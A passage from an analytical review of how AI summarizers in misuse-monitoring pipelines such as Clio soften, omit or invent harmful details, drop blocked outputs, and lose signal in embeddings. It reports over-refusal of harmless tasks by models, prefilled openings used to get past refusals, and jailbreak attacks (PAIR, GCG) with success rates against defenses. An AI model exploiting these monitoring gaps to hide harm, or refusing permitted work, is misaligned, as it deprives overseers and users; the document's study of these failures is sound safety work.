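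Models may also soften wording because they write in a polite, formal style by default. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training a model to follow instructions also changes its style. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, describes a "positivity bias", meaning that models tend to write in a more positive tone than people do. It warns that this bias could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

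The paraphrasing results offer some support for the idea that at least part of the softening comes from a general preference for formal language. Nearly half of the informal sentences changed level, and most of those became polite. Informal sentences by definition contained nothing offensive, so avoiding offensive words would not explain these changes.

A summary can describe something serious, such as a death threat, in formal language without hiding it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal stories used longer words, fewer contractions and fewer first-person words. In one case, a young person writing about a breakup said "I'm absolutely broken", and the model changed this to "Even so, I am absolutely broken". The rewrite is stiffer, and the researchers argue that such changes alter the emotional texture, but the reader still learns how unhappy the writer is.

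A third possible cause is compression. A summarizer with two sentences for a long conversation needs words that cover several things at once, as general words do. Nobody has yet separated this effect from those of the other causes, but Rickman's data offer some evidence. The summaries of the male and female notes had the same length limits, and Gemma included the man's three illnesses, so lack of space can't fully explain why it wrote "health complications" for the woman.

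Rickman also generated summaries at six length settings, from a limit of 50 tokens to no limit. One sentiment program scored the longer summaries as more positive, and another scored them as more negative. The two programs' scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so they were barely measuring the same thing. A more useful experiment would vary the length and count how many specific harms each summary names.

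Developers may also encourage softening through their standards for a good summary. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of methods for controlling summaries, holds that summaries must not reproduce hateful, harassing or threatening language, and checks them with programs that score toxicity. *When Bigger Isn't Better* counts neutral wording as a merit. Both standards are reasonable for news, where a summary should not add abuse or take sides. But a summary that leaves out a threat would get a good toxicity score, so a developer who selected models by that score could choose one that omits threats.

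## Omitted and invented details

Even a summarizer with no preference for mild language has to leave out most of a conversation. The length limit, the question the model has to answer, and the ban on names partly determine what a system like Clio leaves out. Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", but these instructions probably still apply. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the prompts as "substantially the same" as those of 2024.

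### Two sentences for a whole conversation

Clio limits summaries to two sentences, regardless of the conversation's length. Tamkin and colleagues allow 100 tokens in their cost estimate for the summary of an average conversation, a tenth of its length, so the summary of a conversation twenty times as long would be a much smaller fraction of it.

A summary of a long conversation might omit a single dangerous request, such as a student's question about making a toxic gas at home in the middle of thirty turns of chemistry coursework. When Anthropic staff checked Clio's summaries by hand, they found omissions mainly in long conversations on several topics, although the summaries usually kept the more harmful requests.

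*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 models left out when summarizing ordinary conversations. The models summarized 1,800 conversations of six kinds, from text messages to film scripts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts of each conversation and reviewed its own list, and the researchers made the final decision on the facts it flagged. Another model then checked which key facts each summary contained. The models' average scores for including key facts ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%.

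| Kind of conversation | Average tokens | Key facts per conversation | Kept by GPT-4o mini | Kept by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 9 | 68.9% | 81.8% |
| Customer service | 266 | 10 | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 21 | 60.8% | 91.2% |
| Media interview | 1,683 | 15 | 43.4% | 70.1% |
| Meeting | 10,261 | 20 | 27.6% | 80.7% |
| Screenplay | 12,868 | 18 | 26.3% | 75.1% |

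GPT-4o mini, which Kura uses by default, kept about 70% of the key facts in short chats but only about a quarter in meetings and screenplays. Medical consultations had the most key facts, and the model still kept 61% of them, so the number of facts doesn't explain the drop. Small models apparently have trouble finding the important facts in a long text.

GPT-5 did much better on long conversations, perhaps partly because it wrote more. The prompt, "Summarize the above conversation", set no length limit. A limit like Clio's would probably lower all these scores, because twenty key facts from a meeting will rarely fit into two sentences. But a monitor needs only the facts that reveal harm, and the study didn't score those separately. It also tested no Claude models.

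Where a request falls in a conversation also affects whether a summary includes it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries of 192 chats between people and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the summaries, and trained annotators marked the errors. The model was told to include all necessary details and wrote up to nine sentences, yet 29.7% of its summaries skipped at least one turn completely. The skipped turns were most often in the middle of the conversation, where the student asked about the gas. Many of them were probably trivial, because the annotators counted every turn except greetings.

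Some harmful turns may never reach the summarizer. In one of Clio's two sampling methods, Anthropic randomly samples Claude's replies and gives the summarizer the transcript only up to the latest sampled reply, so anything the user asked later is missing. Anthropic used the other method, which includes the conversation up to its most recent turn, when it compared concern scores with its safety classifiers.

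### What the question leaves out

For the request facet, the model answers the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Both "overall" and the singular "request" favor the topic that takes up most of the conversation. For the student, "help with chemistry coursework" is therefore a correct answer, even though it omits the toxic gas.

In its study of common uses of Claude, Anthropic instead asked what task the model had to perform, which also calls for a single answer. When a conversation contains several requests, a model can answer either question by choosing one request or by using a phrase broad enough to cover them all. A broad phrase such as "help with chemistry questions" softens the dangerous request instead of omitting it.

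An analyst looking for misuse could add a facet for the most harmful thing the user requested, if any. The concern score already partly serves this purpose, and its prompt omits both the two-sentence limit and the privacy rules. The student's conversation could therefore get a bland summary and a high score that alerts an analyst to a problem without identifying it.

### Names, tools and targets

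Clio's prompt bans names, locations, phone numbers and other personal details. It repeats the ban on proper nouns in its last line but includes the instruction to be specific about harm only once. Anthropic also supplies the first words of the model's answer, which describe the answer as "privacy-preserving".

The privacy rules cover organizations as well as people. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization, such as a business with 15 employees. If a user asks how to break into a particular hospital's network, the summary should not name the hospital. It may still mention "a hospital", which keeps the harm clear, but if it mentions only "a computer network", the request could seem to be about the user's own network.

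Software names pose a similar problem because most are proper nouns. Metasploit, for example, is a toolkit that both security testers and criminals use to break into computers. "A toolkit for exploiting security flaws" would adequately replace the name, but "a software tool" would not.

Summaries are probably more likely to name dangerous substances. The prompt's example answer names anthrax, which is a common noun even though the prompt capitalizes it, and a model that follows the example would presumably also name ricin or sarin. However, none of the examples shows how to handle a named tool or target, and the prompt doesn't tell the model to replace a name with a description of the type of thing it refers to.

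Claude 3 Haiku applied the ban on proper nouns unevenly. Three of the six WildChat summaries that Tamkin and colleagues print contain proper nouns: England, Minecraft and Jailbreak, a Roblox game. Another omits "trainer.train", the code the user was asking about, although the ban may not cover it. An analyst therefore can't assume that a name missing from a summary was also missing from the conversation.

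The rules remove a lot of private information. Tamkin and colleagues used a model to rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at each stage, and found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and almost none of the cluster descriptions. But *CLIOPATRA*, released in March 2026, found that private medical details from synthetic chats could leak from a local copy of Clio in up to 65% of cases despite Clio's layered rules.

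Tamkin and colleagues describe losing detail to protect privacy as a fundamental limitation, inherent in the system's purpose, rather than an operational one that better models or prompts might fix. This loss is easy to accept in usage studies, because a study of how people use Claude at work doesn't need their employers' names.

The case for banning names is weaker in safety runs, since authorized staff may eventually see the names anyway when they review an account. The ban still protects the many innocent users whose summaries staff also browse. Replacing each name with a type, such as "a hospital" or "a remote-access tool", would give those users most of the same protection and lose much less information about the harm.

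### Facts lost from serious cases

Rickman's *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* is testing whether models keep facts relevant to public safety when they summarize long documents such as judges' sentencing remarks and offending histories. The project compares shoplifting cases with terrorism cases, which offers some evidence on whether models omit more when the subject is more serious. As of August 2025 it covered six models, including Claude 3 Haiku, which wrote Clio's summaries in 2024.

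Rickman checked for each fact both by looking for an exact match and by comparing embeddings. In the embedding comparison, a fact counted as kept if its similarity to the matching text exceeded 0.85. The two methods gave nearly the same results for shoplifting, so the table shows only the exact matches.

| Model | Shoplifting, exact match | Terrorism, exact match | Terrorism, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
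| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.1% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.4% | 93.7% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96.9% | 92.4% | 79.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 99.9% | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.6% | 71.8% | 60.6% |
| All models | 92.7% | 84.3% | 73.8% |

All six models kept fewer facts from the terrorism cases. To estimate the overall difference, Rickman fitted this regression:

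logit(Pr(kept)) = β₀ + β₁ · terrorism + u_model + u_case

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that a summary keeps a fact divided by the probability that it doesn't. The variable "terrorism" is 1 for a terrorism case and 0 for shoplifting, so β₁ measures the difference between them. The two u terms allow for differences in how well models perform and how hard cases are. With exact matching, the odds of keeping a fact in a terrorism case were 0.40 times the odds in a shoplifting case.

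Rickman interprets this as terrorism summaries being "about 40% as likely" to include a given fact, which overstates the gap because the ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The summaries kept 84.3% of facts in terrorism cases and 92.7% in shoplifting cases, so a terrorism summary was about 91% as likely to include a fact. A more useful comparison is how much the models omitted, which was about 7% of the facts in shoplifting cases and 16% in terrorism cases, or 26% by the similarity measure.

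Terrorism cases may be longer or more complicated, or involve facts that are harder to match, so the results don't show that the models avoided terrorism as a subject. Rickman's earlier study of care records avoided this problem by changing only the gender in each document. A comparable test here would use the same document twice and change only the offense.

Haiku's score on shoplifting may be the more worrying result for Clio. Haiku lost nearly a quarter of the facts even in the less serious cases, where every other model lost less than 8%. Court documents differ from chats, and Rickman was testing for more facts than a monitor would need, but the result is a reason to check any small model's summaries before relying on them.

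### Dropped qualifiers

Omitting a few words from a summary can change the meaning of a request. "How do I track a phone without the owner noticing?" is a question about stalking, but without its last four words it could come from someone who has lost a phone. Omissions can also make a harmless user look suspicious, such as when a summary drops "on my own network" from a question about hacking.

Nobody seems to have measured omitted or invented details in summaries of conversations about misuse, but a similar problem has been studied in science. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles to find conclusions that had become broader. One abstract reported that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo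 over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. The results varied greatly between models, and summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from the abstracts.

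Peters and Chin-Yee also tested a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Compared with a plain request for a summary, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to large. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a broader conclusion once summarized.

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
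|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made DeepSeek's summaries much worse, hardly changed Llama's, and seems to have helped Claude's. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that mentioning inaccuracies might make a model more likely to produce them, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Clio's prompt calls for specificity instead, which may have a different effect. Anyone who adds an instruction to a summarizer should therefore test its effect on the model they use.

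Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, appears to be a safer remedy. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Clio's summarizer ran at 0.2 in 2024.

### How often summaries invent things

Zhou and colleagues divided their models' summaries into about 1.1 million short statements and used a model to check each one against the conversation. Depending on the summarizer, the conversations supported between 91.0% and 96.4% of the statements. Ramnath and colleagues counted whole summaries rather than individual statements, and found that 70.3% contained something invented or distorted.

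The two results are compatible, because one counts statements and the other counts summaries. If a summary makes n statements and each has a probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − pⁿ

The summaries in Zhou and colleagues' study contained about 22 statements on average. If each statement has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one error is 68% for a summary of that length and 19% for a two-sentence summary with four statements. These figures are rough because they assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Still, they suggest that Clio's length limit helps, because a summary with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong.

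Zhou and colleagues used a model to check the statements. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported statements, was 87%. Only about one statement in twenty was unsupported, so even a modest number of mistakes by the checker could change the measured rate considerably. Ramnath and colleagues used human annotators, but they tested only one model and counted small distortions that a monitor could ignore.

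A model that omits less may also invent more. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. That version kept 68.9% of the key facts, compared with 59.8% for the other, but a smaller share of its statements were supported (93.9% compared with 95.3%).

### Who said what, and what happened

One of the most damaging fabrications in summaries used for monitoring is to confuse what the user said with what the assistant said. For example, if a user asks about a medicine's side effects and the assistant warns that an overdose can kill, the summary might describe the user as asking about fatal doses.

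The Clio paper's examples may include a harmless error of this kind. A WildChat user asked for a few concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". According to Haiku's summary, the user wanted to discuss concepts "such as time, money, rights, beauty" and several others. The user's message, as Tamkin and colleagues print it, contains none of these examples, so they probably came from the assistant's reply.

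In Ramnath and colleagues' study, 24% of summaries either attributed words to the wrong speaker or put turns in the wrong order. The order matters because users often rephrase a request after a refusal. For example, an assistant might refuse to write malware, then write it after the user claims to be teaching a class. If a summary reverses the two replies, the assistant will seem to have refused in the end. A summary that stops at the refusal gives the same false impression.

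A summarizer can also make the opposite mistake and report that the assistant complied when it refused. An investigator who opened the conversation would soon notice, but a count of harmful answers based on summaries alone would be too high. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ramnath and colleagues counted this mistake separately, so their error rates don't show how common it is.

Summaries also often present a speaker's claim as fact, an error that Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion and found in 20.8% of summaries. In one of their examples, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe and the summary reports that it began to do so, although the conversation doesn't show whether it did. The researchers consider this acceptable when little is at stake. In monitoring, the error could hide misuse, because people who want dangerous information have a reason to lie about their jobs.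 For example, "a nurse asked which drugs are undetectable" is much more reassuring than "the user, who said they were a nurse, asked which drugs are undetectable."

### Slang, sarcasm and recent events

Casual language seems to make fabrication more likely. Most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested made the highest share of unsupported statements when summarizing everyday chats, even though these were the shortest conversations. GPT-5's statements were correct 98.2% of the time for meetings and 93.1% for everyday chats.

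Clio's summarizer may misread slang and sarcasm, which can make a summary omit harmful content or invent it. A user who wants to know whether the "blues" from a "plug" are safe is asking about pills from a drug dealer, but a literal summary would omit the drugs. If someone writes "great, I'll just burn the office down then" after failing to fix a printer, they are only annoyed, but a literal summary would include a threat of arson.

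Tamkin and colleagues also note that the summarizer may miss new developments in the news. A model's knowledge ends with its training data. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Anthropic used Clio to watch for misuse before the US election that November. Joe Biden left the race in July, so a summarizer that still treated him as the candidate could misread a conversation about his party's campaign, or "correct" it. Ramnath and colleagues count such corrections as errors, along with any other explanation the summarizer adds from outside the conversation. They found these additions mostly at the end of summaries.

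### Questions that force an answer

The question a model is asked about a conversation can lead it to invent details. In guidance for outside researchers who used Anthropic Insights in 2026, Anthropic warns that if a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one, whether or not the conversation supports it. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude toward running and might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity.

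Anthropic describes this problem as especially common and serious in questions about harm. If a facet is worded as a question about what went wrong in each conversation, Claude's summaries will report problems even in ordinary ones, and the resulting clusters will exaggerate the number and severity of problems. Bad wording can also make all of a facet's results unusable. Anthropic staff strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made one facet's cluster descriptions misleading, so Anthropic withheld all the results for that facet from researchers at the University of Oxford.

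Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. A facet covering the student's toxic gas would need one of these safeguards, since most conversations contain no harmful request. But either safeguard could reintroduce omissions. A model that overlooks a subtle threat can answer "nothing notable", and a classifier that misses the threat will remove the conversation before the model is asked about it.

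## Refusals, blocked output and instructions to name the harm

A conversation that contains harmful content may end up with no usable summary, either because the summarizer declines to describe the content or because a safety filter run by the model's provider blocks the output. Analysts can mistake either case for a refusal by the assistant in the original conversation.

### What a refusal leaves in the data

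Suppose a user asks an assistant how to make a nerve agent. The table shows what a pipeline might store if its developers haven't planned for refusals.

| What happened | Stored summary | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refused the user | The user asked how to make a nerve agent and the assistant refused. | The record joins others about chemical weapons. |
| The summarizer refused to describe the conversation | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | The record joins other apologies. |
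| The provider's filter blocked the summary | (blank) | The pipeline drops the record. |

The apologies can mislead an analyst. K-means has to put each one in a cluster, and because they resemble one another more than they resemble descriptions of conversations, many will end up together, whether the users asked about weapons, fraud or abuse. The model that labels the clusters might name their cluster "Decline to assist with harmful requests". An analyst would then think the assistant refused in these conversations, although it may have complied in every one.

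### How providers signal a blocked answer

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* describes three ways the company's API can turn down a request. If the request fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. If the model itself refuses, the API returns the refusal as ordinary text. If a safety classifier intervenes, the API sets the stop reason field to "refusal".

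A classifier refusal counts as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. When a developer submits a set of requests together as a batch, the API marks any refused request as "succeeded". A company could summarize 100,000 conversations, see no errors, and still have blank summaries for many of the worst ones.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a response that the classifier blocks from the start has no content but may include a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". This label is worth keeping because an analyst learns more from a blank summary marked "bio" than from an apology. The classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete text. Otherwise, a pipeline might store a fragment such as "The user asked for" as a summary.

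Some blank answers are unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes cases in which the model ends its turn without returning anything, typically after using a tool. The stop reason is then "end_turn", so a developer needs to check this field as well as the text.

Anthropic's refusal categories cover requests that could enable harm, and their descriptions make no exception for summarizing what someone else wrote. Anthropic warns that harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity can also trigger the classifiers. A summarizer receives the whole conversation, including any malware in it, so the classifiers are likely to block some summaries. Anthropic charges for refusals that return no text in the "bio" category, where it measures few false alarms, but not in the "cyber" category. This suggests that mistaken blocks are more common in cybersecurity.

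Developers can have the API retry a blocked request on another Claude model. A retry usually gets an answer, but the second model may be less capable, so the weaker summaries could be concentrated among the harmful conversations. Developers can check for this because the response includes the name of the model that produced it. If the second model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, which could easily happen in a large run with many refusals.

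### Recognizing a refusal written as text

OpenAI's models can also signal refusals in more than one way. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, researchers asked models to repeat supplied text, and GPT-5's responses included ordinary sentences as well as structured flags and error codes. To find refusals among the sentences, the researchers read the responses from each model's first run and compiled a list of telltale phrases. Some refusals were about length rather than content. GPT-4.1, for example, apologized that a text was too long to repeat, so the researchers shortened such texts and tried again.

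In monitoring, phrase lists can also discard correct summaries. The correct summary in the table above contains the word "refused", so a pipeline that deleted every summary with that word would lose it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to edit texts, some of them hateful, and then had Llama 3.1 70B judge whether each result could itself be a social media post. This method was more flexible than matching keywords and worked better. The equivalent check for summaries is whether the text describes a conversation.

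The researchers then removed the refusals from their analysis to avoid biasing it. That is reasonable in a study of how models edit opinions, but a monitoring team that did the same would lose some of the conversations it was looking for.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports cases in which a model refused to help and then provided other harmful content. A summarizer's answer could likewise begin with an apology and then describe the conversation, so a pipeline shouldn't delete every answer that begins this way.

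### How a low failure rate can hide a high one

A company that counts its failed summaries may find a reassuringly low number. Suppose it summarizes 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which are about weapons. The summarizer fails on 300 of the weapons conversations, or 30%, and on 1,700 of the other 99,000, or about 1.72%. The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the conversations:

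0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.0172 ≈ 0.02

The company sees a failure rate of 2%. If it drops the failures, 700 weapons conversations remain among 98,000, so their share appears to be 0.7% instead of 1%. The 300 missing conversations may also differ from the 700 that remain, because a summarizer is more likely to refuse a request for a working bomb design than a question about gun laws.

An overall failure rate of 2% can include a 30% rate in any category that makes up less than about a fifteenth of the conversations (0.02 / 0.30). Most kinds of serious misuse are probably much rarer than that. If only 100 of the 100,000 conversations were about weapons and the summarizer failed on all of them, they would add a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. To detect this, the company would have to count failures by category, using a label that doesn't depend on the summary, such as the concern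 score or a classifier's flag.

### Refusal rates on harmful text

Recent measurements of refusal come mostly from tasks related to summarizing, such as labeling and rewriting. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening for biological weapons risks, models screened 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Overall refusal rate |
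|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44.5% |

Both models that refused did so more often for the dangerous class, as in the weapons example. The detection rates in *BioFirewall* cover only the sequences a model screened, not those it refused. If Opus 4.8 had flagged every toxin stand-in it screened, its detection rate would have been 100%, even though it would have caught only 29 of the 100 stand-ins.

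Haiku's result is encouraging for monitoring because companies have good reason to choose small, cheap models for summaries. But the result concerns sequences, which are strings of letters, and a model might respond differently to a conversation in which someone plans a murder.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a task closer to summarizing. Nine models were asked to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language, a request with an obviously harmless purpose. Their refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of texts. The open model Mixtral had the lowest rate of any model on one collection (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), so a test on one kind of harmful text can be misleading.

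The researchers think the second collection caused more refusals because it contains many more names of ethnic and other social groups. If summarizers react the same way, they would be most likely to refuse to summarize conversations that name the people a user wants to attack.

The rates in the earlier studies vary just as widely, from about one in 300 for GPT-4o mini's paraphrases to 44% for the interviews with survivors of gun violence. A company couldn't predict from these figures how often its summarizer will refuse, so it would have to measure the rate on its own conversations.

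Training a model for the task may reduce refusals. Further training on translation made Llama 3.1 8B refuse fewer toxic texts. For *Translate, then Detect*, human annotators checked a sample of the retrained model's apparent refusals and found that all of them were valid translations. A company could similarly train a model to summarize conversations, including harmful ones, but the translation result doesn't show whether the summaries would be accurate.

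### Clio's instructions to name the harm

An approach that takes less work is to write a prompt that discourages refusals. One such prompt, which Tamkin and colleagues published for Clio's summarizer, includes the instruction "Do not hesitate to handle socially harmful or sensitive topics" and explains that effective monitoring requires specificity. It also includes the anthrax example, in which a dangerous request is named in plain words, and the beginning of the model's answer, starting with "Sure".

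Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so the supplied opening influences what comes next. For the request facet, the opening ends with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". An apology would be a strange way to finish that sentence, so the model is more likely to continue with a description.

Supplying the opening of the sentence might only replace visible refusals with softened summaries. A model that would otherwise refuse could complete the sentence with "discuss a sensitive topic", which is grammatical and true but nearly useless. Developers can find refusals by searching for apologies, but a softened summary looks like any other. The instruction to be specific is meant to prevent this, so combining it with the supplied opening may work better than the opening alone.

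The prompt for the concern score keeps the instruction not to hesitate but omits the anthrax example. The answer must be a single number, so a refusal is easy to detect. An analyst could look for lost summaries by listing conversations with a high score but no usable description.

Later stages have similar instructions. The model that names clusters is told that "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" is better than a general name, and its answer begins with a promise to be precise and descriptive. When building the hierarchy, the model is told that the work will improve safety and that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This preference could help keep a harmful group visible under a broad heading, but it could also make a mixed group look worse than it is.

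Tamkin and colleagues report no comparison of Clio with and without these measures, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each one contributes. The measures evidently didn't fully solve the problem, since the researchers cite Claude's evasiveness as a likely reason for Clio's lower accuracy on harmful synthetic conversations. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports that a simple prompt to clean up and explain a hateful meme's text would often produce an apology or a filtered answer, so the researchers instead told the model to preserve the offensive expressions and list them alongside its explanation.

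### Supplied openings on newer Claude models

Developers can no longer write the beginning of the final answer for the newest models, as Clio did for its model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that the API returns an error for this starting with the Claude 4.6 models, though earlier models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 still allow it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers used this technique to get around unnecessary refusals, but says that Claude has become much better at refusing appropriately and that a clear prompt should be enough.

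The guide gives no figures for this claim, and Sonnet 5's refusals of harmless sequences are some reason for caution. Anthropic also suggests structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format. This would suit the concern score, which must be one of five numbers. It would help less with summaries, because the model could still fill the text field with an apology instead of a description.

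Developers who reuse Clio's published prompts on newer models could also get refusals that have nothing to do with harmful conversations. The prompts for building the hierarchy include an instruction to reason in a "scratchpad" before answering. Anthropic now lists scratchpads as a common cause of "reasoning_extraction" refusals, a category that covers attempts to make a model reveal its internal reasoning. Anthropic may run Clio under different rules.

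### A summarizer trained to look for harm

Rahman and Harris (2025), in *Summary the Savior*, went further than Clio and trained a summarizer specifically to bring out harmful content. They wanted to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing something its developers have prohibited. Their system handles each prompt in three steps:

1. A model extracts harmful keywords from the prompt.
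2. A second model summarizes the prompt, guided by those keywords and by fixed ones such as "illegal" and "adult". It also has to say whether the prompt is harmful, harmless or ambiguous, and why.
3. A simple classifier reads the summary and assigns one of the three labels.

The system blocks harmful prompts and passes ambiguous ones to the assistant with a warning to be careful. For example, a request for a story about a fake charity that conceals a crime is ambiguous. Both models are versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The first was trained on keywords from GPT-4, and the second on example summaries from Llama 3.1 70B.

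Rahman and Harris trained eleven kinds of classifier on the original prompts and then on the summaries. Their accuracy ranged from 66% to 81% with the prompts and was 94% or 95% with the summaries, including for simple classifiers that only count words.

This improvement doesn't show that the summaries described the prompts better. The summarizer had to include a verdict, so a classifier could do well just by finding the word "harmful". Llama 3.1 70B also labeled the data, so the test largely measured whether the small model had learned to repeat the larger one's judgments. Rahman and Harris acknowledge that people should have been more involved in creating the data. They didn't measure how well the classifiers would do with ordinary summaries, but they give one example in which an ordinary summary of a sexual request disguised as a coding task "blurred out the important details".

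A second test offers better evidence because it measured whether attacks succeeded. It used 100 prompts for each of four kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the success rates against Vicuna-13B, the most vulnerable of three target models, alone and with two defenses. One of the defenses, Llama Guard, is a model from Meta that classifies the original prompt.

| Attack | No defense | Llama Guard | *Summary the Savior* |
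|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | 69% | 39% | 22% |
| GCG, which adds a computed string of text | 80% | 13% | 0% |
| JB-Chat, prompts written by people | 90% | 4% | 0% |
| Prompts refined by random search | 89% | 45% | 0% |

The system classified the prompts behind the 22% as ambiguous, and Vicuna answered them despite the warning. Another defense, Erase-and-Check, stopped all the PAIR attacks on Vicuna but did worse on the other three kinds of attack. The system's training data also drew on the benchmark that supplied the attacks, so it may have included some of the same requests.

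A summarizer that called everything harmful would have stopped every attack, so false alarms matter too. Rahman and Harris tested 200 mostly harmless prompts, some on sensitive subjects, and the system called 8% of them ambiguous. Refusal rates stayed at 3% for Vicuna and 7% for Llama 2, which suggests that the system rarely called a harmless prompt harmful. If it had also blocked the ambiguous prompts, the rates would have risen to 9% and 12%.

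These results suggest that even a small, old model can learn to find harm in a disguised request when it is trained and instructed to do so. But the system summarizes single prompts, and a long conversation with one dangerous question in the middle may be harder. The verdict in each summary also conflicts with Clio's rule to assume neither good nor bad faith. A monitoring team could use the keyword step without the verdict, to tell the summarizer which dangerous items to mention. It would need a better keyword extractor, because this one's keywords overlapped only modestly with GPT-4's, scoring 39% for single words.

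## How a distorted summary misleads embedding and clustering

Clio's later stages work from the summaries alone, so if a summary has lost the harm, none of them can put it back.

### What later stages cannot recover

Suppose two conversations get the same summary: "The user asked for help communicating with a family member about finances." One user wants to split a phone bill with a brother, and the other is trying to get an aunt's savings. The embedding model turns identical sentences into identical numbers, so k-means can't separate the two conversations. A better embedding model or clustering algorithm couldn't separate them either.

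Information theory has a general rule for this, called the data-processing inequality. Let H be whether a conversation is harmful, S its summary, and E an embedding computed only from S. Then:

I(H; E) ≤ I(H; S)

Mutual information, I(H; E), measures how much knowing E reduces uncertainty about H. Processing a summary can't add information about the harm that the summary didn't contain. This also applies to the clusters and their names if S stands for all the summaries in a run.

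If 5,000 conversations share that summary and 80 of them are frauds, a later stage can at best assign each conversation a 1.6% chance of fraud, because the summaries don't distinguish the 80 from the rest.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Position*, a paper on what embeddings should represent, that embeddings often determine which texts a practical system groups or passes on. If the embeddings drop an important signal, later components may never receive it.

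*CALLIOPE* criticizes pipelines like Clio as "arguably convoluted and lossy", because they turn rich text into a fixed list of numbers and then try to reconstruct a description. Calliope instead has a language model read each summary and pick a topic from a list, which avoids the loss from embedding but not the loss from summarizing. A model extracts keywords from each conversation when it writes the summary, and Calliope builds its list of topics from these keywords. Keywords such as "guilt" and "savings" might lead it to create a topic about pressuring relatives. But it could still file those conversations under family finance, because it assigns topics using only the softened summaries.

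Urania also embeds only summaries, although Google's overview describes it as embedding the conversations themselves. A prompt printed in *Urania* instructs a model to produce several facets, including the one-sentence summary of up to 20 words that the system embeds. The system describes clusters from keywords, so a harm that is common within a cluster could still appear in the description even if the summaries soften it.

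### How embeddings handle hints, euphemisms and refusals

Some softened summaries still contain hints of the harm. A person might recognize such a hint, but Clio's clusters will reflect it only if the embedding captures it.

Sun and colleagues tested embeddings on seven datasets about implied meaning, such as a speaker's attitude or hate speech without open insults. They compared the embeddings with a baseline that represents a text by the words it contains. The table shows the accuracy of some models.

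| Method | Implicit hate speech | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.5% | 44.8% |
| Word baseline | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| Sentence-BERT | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| GIST-Large | 64.2% | 69.3% |
| GTE-Qwen | 65.6% | 75.2% |
| OpenAI-Large | 67.1% | 75.0% |

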